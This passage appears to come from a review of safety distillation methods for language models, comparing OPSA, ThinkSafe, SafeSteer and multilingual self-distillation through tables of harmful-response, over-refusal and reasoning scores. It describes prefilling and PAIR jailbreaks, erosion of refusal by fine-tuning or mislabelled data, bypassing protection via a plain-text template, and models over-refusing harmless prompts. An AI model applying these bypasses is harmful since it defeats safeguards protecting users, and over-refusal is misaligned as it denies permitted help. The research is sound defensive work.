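| | Harmful (%): before | Harmful (%): after | Ability: before | Ability: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 0.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
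| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 3.5 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

All four models were fairly safe to begin with, and Llama-3-8B barely changed. These figures come from models that always output their most probable token. When Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 instead, Llama-3.2-3B's ability score fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its score on one set of maths problems from 35.4 to 23.8. A provider would need to test the student at the temperature its customers use.

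### OPSA's hidden instruction

A model can learn to behave as if it had been given an instruction, even when the instruction is absent. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) traces this idea to "context distillation", which Snell and colleagues described in 2022. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to refusal in a method called OPSA. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a similar method that uses a written safety policy.

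OPSA works as follows:

1. Put each of 30 candidate instructions in front of a set of harmful prompts. Measure its "teacher flip rate", the share of prompts for which it changes the model's answer from unsafe to safe, and keep the instruction with the highest rate.
2. Have the student answer a training prompt without any instruction.
3. Give a frozen copy of the starting model the same prompt with a hidden instruction in front. For a harmful prompt, the instruction permits only a refusal. For a harmless one, it requires a helpful answer and forbids refusing.
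4. Run this teacher over the student's answer to get its probabilities at every position.
5. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

With c for the hidden instruction, x for the prompt and y for the student's answer, the loss is:

L = Σₜ KL( p_teacher(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_student(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues averaged this divergence with its reverse, in which the student comes first.

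The choice of instruction has a large effect. In small-scale runs on Qwen3-0.6B, an instruction with a flip rate of 11% produced students that answered 73.0% of HarmBench prompts harmfully, while one with a flip rate of 77.5% reduced this to 5.1%. Over-refusal also rose, although Fu and colleagues write that it did not rise correspondingly. In their own figures, the refusal rate on WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts, went from 0.3% to 23.5%, and it rose on the other two models they tested as well.

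SafeSteer argues for steering the teacher's activations instead of giving it a safety instruction. Li and colleagues found that a teacher with a safety instruction gave harmful answers up to 4.5% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.07% for the steered teacher. However, they tried only one short, general instruction, and a teacher that refuses nearly everything will also do well on any test of harmful prompts.

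### Where OPSA's updates fall

OPSA computes its loss over the whole vocabulary at every position, without a list of safety tokens. The gradient is small where teacher and student agree, so most of the training signal comes from positions where the hidden instruction changes what the model would write next.

Fu and colleagues found those places in 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B wrote to harmful prompts. The divergence between the teacher and the starting model peaked in the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. It was especially large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly".

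Much of the signal still has nothing to do with refusal. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind LookAhead Tuning) examined the same kind of training. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, but 71% of those tokens were irrelevant to safety. Many of the irrelevant tokens were punctuation, common words or changes of wording caused by the instruction.

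Liu and colleagues also found that the teacher became less able to steer an unsafe answer back to safety as the answer grew longer. Peng and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave an aligned model the opening of a harmful answer. EOPSA therefore stops the student's answers early at first, allows longer ones as training progresses, and trains only on tokens it classifies as relevant to safety. On three models, EOPSA was safer on average than OPSA and scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher on reasoning, although it used only about 2% of the tokens.

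### The safety tax

Safety training can reduce a model's ability to reason, a loss that researchers call the "safety tax". For example, SafeChain trains a model on safe answers from a larger external teacher. Fu and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-0.6B's average score on five maths, science and coding benchmarks from 51.7% to 39.1%.

Text from an external teacher differs from what the student would write. SDFT tries to close the same gap by rewriting customer data. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its own safety data instead of using an external teacher. A frozen copy of the model answers harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse, and harmless prompts without that instruction. A guard model removes unsafe answers, and the student trains on the remaining text as hard labels. This is off-policy self-distillation, because the answers stay fixed while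 the student changes.

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with both methods on three Qwen3 models and two R1-Distill reasoning models from DeepSeek. All three methods used prompts from the same dataset. Each cell gives a safety score, followed by the average reasoning score.

| | Starting model | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 71.0 / 39.1 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
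| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 79.3 / 84.3 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

The safety score is 100 minus the average of five percentages: harmful-response rates on three tests and over-refusal rates on two. OPSA's largest gains over ThinkSafe in this score, 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B, therefore combine fewer harmful answers with fewer unnecessary refusals. On Qwen3-0.6B, about three fifths of the gain came from WildBenign, where refusals fell from 24.4% to 7.6%, while the average harmful-response rate fell only from 19.0% to 15.4%. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA produced fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe but raised the average over-refusal rate from 4.6% to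 11.9%.

OPSA reduced the safety tax but did not always remove it. Qwen3-0.6B still lost 3.7 points in reasoning compared with the starting model, while Qwen3-8B gained 2.5.

OPSA corrects early tokens most strongly, and a prefilling attack targets those same tokens by forcing the model to start its reply compliantly. This attack succeeded 14.3% of the time against ThinkSafe's version of R1-Distill-1.5B and 3.6% of the time against OPSA's. OPSA did less well against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the model's replies, and had a higher average attack success rate than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

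### How much comes from training on the student's own answers

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe to on-policy training, but the two methods differ in other ways. OPSA uses soft labels, while ThinkSafe uses hard ones. OPSA also instructs its teacher not to refuse harmless prompts. ThinkSafe has no equivalent instruction, and this difference could explain much of the drop in over-refusal on WildBenign.

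Lee and colleagues ran their own comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, using LoRA. Their safety score averages three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better. An on-policy method much like OPSA scored 28.9 on safety and 45.7 on reasoning, while ThinkSafe scored 29.7 and 44.0. The on-policy method took 37.2 hours to train, and ThinkSafe took about 3 hours, including the time to generate its data. With soft labels on harmless prompts, ThinkSafe scored 26.4 and 45.5 and took about 3.5 hours. Some of the benefit attributed to on-policy training in OPSA's comparison may therefore come from soft labels.

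Liu and colleagues also compared OPSA with ThinkSafe. Each cell gives the average share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely, the over-refusal rate and the reasoning score.

| | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |

OPSA was again safer, by a wide margin on R1-Distill-7B, but it refused two to four times as many harmless prompts. Reasoning scores were about equal. The safety advantage has therefore held up better than the claim that OPSA also reduces over-refusal and preserves reasoning.

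A hidden instruction can also make the student generally less helpful. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, with a teacher whose prompt contained safety principles. In paired comparisons with the starting model, the student won 64.5% of the time on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness. The principles had made the teacher's answers short and cautious. The student-first KL divergence made this worse, because it heavily penalises text the teacher is unlikely to write. Wen and colleagues then trained the teacher to keep its normal style while following the principles, which raised the student's win rates to 77.8% on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness.

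### Whether the safety survives later fine-tuning

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on customisation. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, they distilled safety into a model, then fine-tuned it on maths problems. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a base model. One of the teachers was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages and adding refusals. The table gives the average harmful-response rate across four tests, in percent.

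| How the student learned safety | Before maths | After maths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| On-policy, teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| Off-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| On-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2 | 5.2 |

On-policy distillation made refusal more durable only with the safety-pretrained teacher. SafeSteer and OPSA are closer to the second row, because their teachers are altered copies of models with ordinary safety training. The model in that row ended up slightly worse than the one given safety training without a teacher. Between the last two rows, Shang and colleagues changed both who wrote the answers and the direction of the KL divergence, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two changes.

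Even the best student had little protection against harmful customer data. In a separate test with BeaverTails prompts, it gave harmful responses 21.4% of the time after clean maths training, compared with 38.4% for ordinary safety training. With p = 0.1, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from p = 0.2 the student did no better than ordinary safety training.

These results suggest that a provider shouldn't expect SafeSteer or OPSA to protect a model from later fine-tuning. Applying the teacher's loss during customer fine-tuning, or afterwards to repair the model, seems more promising, but both uses are untested. For a repair, the provider should probably build the teacher from the original aligned model, because both methods need a model that can still refuse when steered or instructed, and a badly damaged one may not.

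SafeSteer would probably be simpler to add than OPSA, since its student trains on only 100 harmful prompts. Building the teacher and choosing the safety tokens takes another 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, but the provider does this only once per starting model. OPSA needs prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. If a provider included a customer's prompts and labelled a harmful one harmless, the hidden instruction would forbid the teacher to refuse it, and the student would learn to comply. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* similarly warns that a wrong hidden context can systematically teach a model the wrong safety boundary.

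## Two cases in which distillation weakened refusal

Distillation can also make an aligned model refuse less. In one study, student models trained on a commercial model's refusals gave more harmful answers than before. In another, aligned students lost some of their tendency to refuse, even though they learned only harmless tasks from aligned teachers.

### Learning refusals from o1-mini

Most safety training data is in English, and many models refuse less reliably in other languages. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026; first presented in 2025) tried to close this gap using o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. They are not the same group as the Zhang and colleagues who developed SLDR.

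Researchers collected o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 prompts from XSafety, a set of 2,800 safety prompts, each in ten languages. They then trained three aligned models with LoRA, using the text of the answers as hard labels.

The test was MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, six of which are not in XSafety. GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid means irrelevant or not a natural sentence. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. The last column gives results from a second round of training on "simple" refusals only.

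| Student | Before | After all of o1-mini's answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma's rise of 16.6 points was the largest, and its rate was at least 18.8% in all five training runs. Qwen3's rise was smaller but just as consistent. Llama's rise could easily be due to chance, because its rate in three other runs was between 11.7% and 12.0%, slightly below where it started. Those runs still didn't make Llama safer. More of its answers were invalid, so its share of safe answers fell from 77.3% to about 71%.

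Part of the increase in Qwen3's harmful answers may reflect better Swahili. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid, and a model can't give harmful instructions if it can't form a sentence. Training made its Swahili somewhat more coherent, and harmful answers increased as invalid ones decreased.

The problem also occurred with larger students and with full fine-tuning. The rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% on Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 4.8% to 11.6% on Gemma-3-12B, but only from 6.9% to 7.7% on Qwen3-14B. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights gave a rate of 19.8%, close to the LoRA result.

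### What the boundary answers explain

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weakening to "boundary" refusals, which are technically safe but come close to harmful content. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, for example, o1-mini condemned him but also discussed motorways and employment. The trained Gemma model went further and listed anti-Semitism among the ideas that had "resonated" with Germans.

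A judge model classified 57.2% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary and 9.7% as neither. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen3 safer than they were at the start, and more than halved Gemma's increase.

This doesn't isolate the effect of boundary answers, because the second round of training also left out the 2,734 answers in the "neither" category. That category includes answers that complied with harmful requests, which would have the same effect as poisoned examples in a customer's file. The new dataset was also 43% smaller and lacked the prompts that had produced the missing answers. Removing only the "neither" answers, or an equal number of answers at random, would have helped to separate these explanations.

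The prompts may account for many of the boundary answers. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes XSafety as including remarks such as "I feel like my life has no meaning" and multiple-choice questions that ask for the unsafe option. A flat refusal is a poor answer to either. Some boundary answers may therefore have been good replies, and removing them could increase over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

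They also suggest that training caused catastrophic forgetting and amplified the teacher's weaknesses. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 70.4% to 62.6% on Llama and from 92.1% to 87.5% on Qwen3. Training on simple refusals alone lowered accuracy about as much, to 61.5% and 87.7%, but made both models safer. The losses of maths ability and refusal therefore have at least partly different causes. Forgetting could still explain why Gemma became more harmful even with simple refusals. Training the models on o1-mini's answers to harmless questions would show how much refusal they lose just from learning another model's text.

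*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that ambivalent answers weaken refusal. The researchers trained reasoning models on answers from DeepSeek-R1 that a guard model had rated safe. In many of these answers, R1 rejected the harmful request but hesitated over its framing, such as whether to play a requested character. In a comparison of training sets with 250 examples each, removing every other risky pattern didn't help, but removing this hesitation too reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

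Filtering out all the risky patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers told R1 to refuse harmful requests immediately, without considering alternatives. The PAIR attack succeeded 13% of the time on average against four student models trained on the new answers, compared with 63% when they were trained on R1's default ones. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from about 2% to 7.5%. Blunt refusals alone weren't enough, since training one 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed refusal with no reasoning left its average attack success rate unchanged at 63.3%.

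### Multilingual self-distillation

A model that refuses well in English can also serve as its own teacher for other languages. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this approach MSD in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. The student receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student writes the answer in the on-policy version, and the teacher writes it in the off-policy version. In both versions, training reduces the KL divergence from student to teacher at every token, so nobody has to supply written refusals.

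MSD gives each token a weight:

wₜ = (1 − Hₜ / ln K) · (1 − p_student(yₜ*))

yₜ* is the teacher's most likely token, and Hₜ is the entropy, or spread, of the teacher's probabilities over its K = 32 most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. The weight is large when the teacher's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens and the student gives yₜ* a low probability. If the first factor is 0.9 and the student gives yₜ* a probability of 0.3, the weight is 0.63. If the student gives it a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.045. The program then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the answer.

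Qin and colleagues trained on XSafety prompts in four languages and tested on MultiJail prompts in ten. They counted both unsafe and invalid answers as failures, so their rates aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. "Knowledge" is accuracy on MMMLU and "maths" is accuracy on MGSM, both multilingual tests. All figures are percentages.

| | Llama-3-8B: failures | Llama-3-8B: knowledge | Llama-3-8B: maths | Qwen3-8B: failures | Qwen3-8B: knowledge | Qwen3-8B: maths |
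|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.2 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 21.7 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Training on GPT-4o's refusals | 8.5 | 17.7 | 20.8 | 17.1 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| MSD, off-policy | 2.9 | 46.6 | 55.9 | 9.9 | 66.9 | 75.5 |
| MSD, on-policy | 2.0 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 10.0 | 66.8 | 74.0 |

MSD solves the problem Zhang and colleagues set out to solve, but it doesn't explain why they failed. In the second row, Qin and colleagues also trained on another model's written refusals to XSafety prompts, and both students became safer. Differences in how invalid answers were counted don't explain the contrast, because failures in Zhang and colleagues' Llama runs still rose from 22.7% to an average of 26.6% when counted as Qin and colleagues did.

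The teacher's instructions may have mattered more. Qin and colleagues told GPT-4o to refuse unsafe requests politely and explain why, whereas many of o1-mini's answers engaged with the topic. But Qin and colleagues also used fewer languages, trained all the weights and searched for good training settings, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

On-policy MSD preserved general ability better than training on GPT-4o's refusals, which cut Llama's knowledge score by more than half. MSD left the score unchanged. Self-distillation can still reduce general ability, depending on what the teacher sees. When it saw a reference refusal instead of the English request and reasoning instruction, Llama's knowledge score fell to 18.6% and its failure rate was 11.6%. Using a different model as the teacher can also improve safety. In a separate test, the larger Qwen3-32B scored answers that Qwen3-8B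 had written, and failures fell from 21.7% to 12.1%.

MSD can't give a model safety that the model lacks in English, and it needs accurate translations of the prompts. It also can't teach a model a language. After off-policy MSD, Qwen3 still failed on 63.8% of Swahili requests, mostly with invalid answers, and only 6.7% were unsafe. Freezing the teacher also matters, as it does in repeated self-distillation. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update, Qwen3's failure rate rose to 35.5%, well above the starting model's. Qin and colleagues report no over-refusal rates.

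### Harmless data and the chat template

In September 2026, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that refusal can weaken when the distillation data contains no harmful requests. They trained three small aligned models on about 11,400 general instructions from Dolly. Each model's teacher was a larger model from the same family. The loss gave equal weight to the written answers and the teacher's probabilities.

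They trained each student once in its own chat template and once in a plain-text template, then tested every student in the chat template. The table gives each student's harmful-response rate on two tests and its ROUGE-L task score, which measures overlap with reference answers.

| Student and training template | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
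| Llama-3.2-3B, non-chat | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, chat | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 16.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, non-chat | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 36.3 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, non-chat | 34.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 41.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |

In every pair, the student trained with the chat template was more harmful and also scored higher on the task. The teacher's probabilities offered little protection. Fine-tuning without a teacher, on the same data in the chat template, gave SORRY-Bench rates of 53.2% on Gemma and 41.7% on Qwen, almost the same as distillation.

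Llama's HarmBench rate of 29.8% after non-chat training looks doubtful, because two other versions of the distillation loss gave about 12.5% and ordinary fine-tuning gave 12.2%. With the chat template, those two versions gave about 26.5%, so the template's effect on Llama doesn't depend on the doubtful figure.

Distilling reasoning, like distilling general instructions, can erode safety. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after a model learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, it was less safe than before in every safety test.

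### Why non-chat training looks safer

Budathoki and colleagues recommend training in the non-chat template and deploying in the chat template when safety is the main concern. But a student trained this way may stay safe in the chat template mainly because little of its training carries over to that template. Gemma's task score rose by only 1.3 points with non-chat training, compared with 7.8 with chat training.

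Tests in the non-chat template support this reading. Non-chat training raised the SORRY-Bench rate in that template from 19.9% to 41.0% on Gemma, from 35.2% to 50.6% on Llama and from 44.9% to 57.7% on Qwen. The students had lost refusal mostly in the format they had trained in. A user who could send plain text to the model could therefore bypass much of the protection, just as changing the template can expose weaknesses in a repaired model.

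Budathoki and colleagues reject the idea that weaker learning explains the lower rates. They point out that the Llama student from non-chat distillation was more harmful on HarmBench than one from ordinary chat fine-tuning, despite a lower task score. But that argument depends on the doubtful 29.8%. They also found that the refusal direction stayed almost unchanged after non-chat training. Its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.97, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 after chat training. But they measured this in the chat template, where the non-chat students had changed little anyway.

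The researchers then gave the teacher and student different templates and concluded that the student's template is the main cause. Judging by their figures, the combination of templates seems to matter more. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 16.9% when only the teacher used the chat template, 18.3% when only the student did, and 51.4% when both did. The researchers don't give task scores for the mismatched pairs, so those students may simply have learned less.

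Mixing the two templates within the training data gave a better compromise.

| Share of examples in chat template | Gemma: SORRY-Bench | Gemma: HarmBench | Gemma: task score | Llama: SORRY-Bench | Llama: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 | 27.4 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 38.9 | 16.9 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 28.6 |
| 80% | 44.4 | 18.5 | 30.2 | 29.9 | 28.7 |
| 100% | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 | 30.9 | 29.0 |

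When half the examples used each template, both students gained about 90% as much in task score as they did with full chat training. Their harm rates on SORRY-Bench also rose, by about 60% as much as with full chat training for Gemma and about a quarter as much for Llama. The increase may be acceptable for Llama, but Gemma's rate was still more than double its starting level.

### Choosing the distillation data

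In the first case, the student was trained on o1-mini's answers to safety prompts, including any that wavered or complied. A provider that uses written refusals should tell the teacher how to refuse and remove answers that comply or waver. It should also sort the prompts beforehand, so that the student learns to support someone in distress and to refuse someone who wants a weapon. Checking the answers for explicit harm isn't enough, since R1's hesitant answers had passed a guard model.

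In the second case, the data contained no harmful requests, so the teacher's refusals never became training targets. Cleaning the data further wouldn't have helped. The provider would need to add harmful prompts paired with refusals or teacher outputs, as dark experience replay does, preferably in the template that customers will use. Budathoki and colleagues didn't test this.

The choice of teacher also matters when the training data is harmless. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), researchers deliberately weakened the safety of teacher models, which then passed some of that weakness to students through harmless training data. The paper advises particular caution when teacher and student share a base architecture, as they do when the teacher is a copy of the student's starting model. A provider should therefore test a teacher's refusals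 even if the teacher will only supply answers to ordinary tasks.
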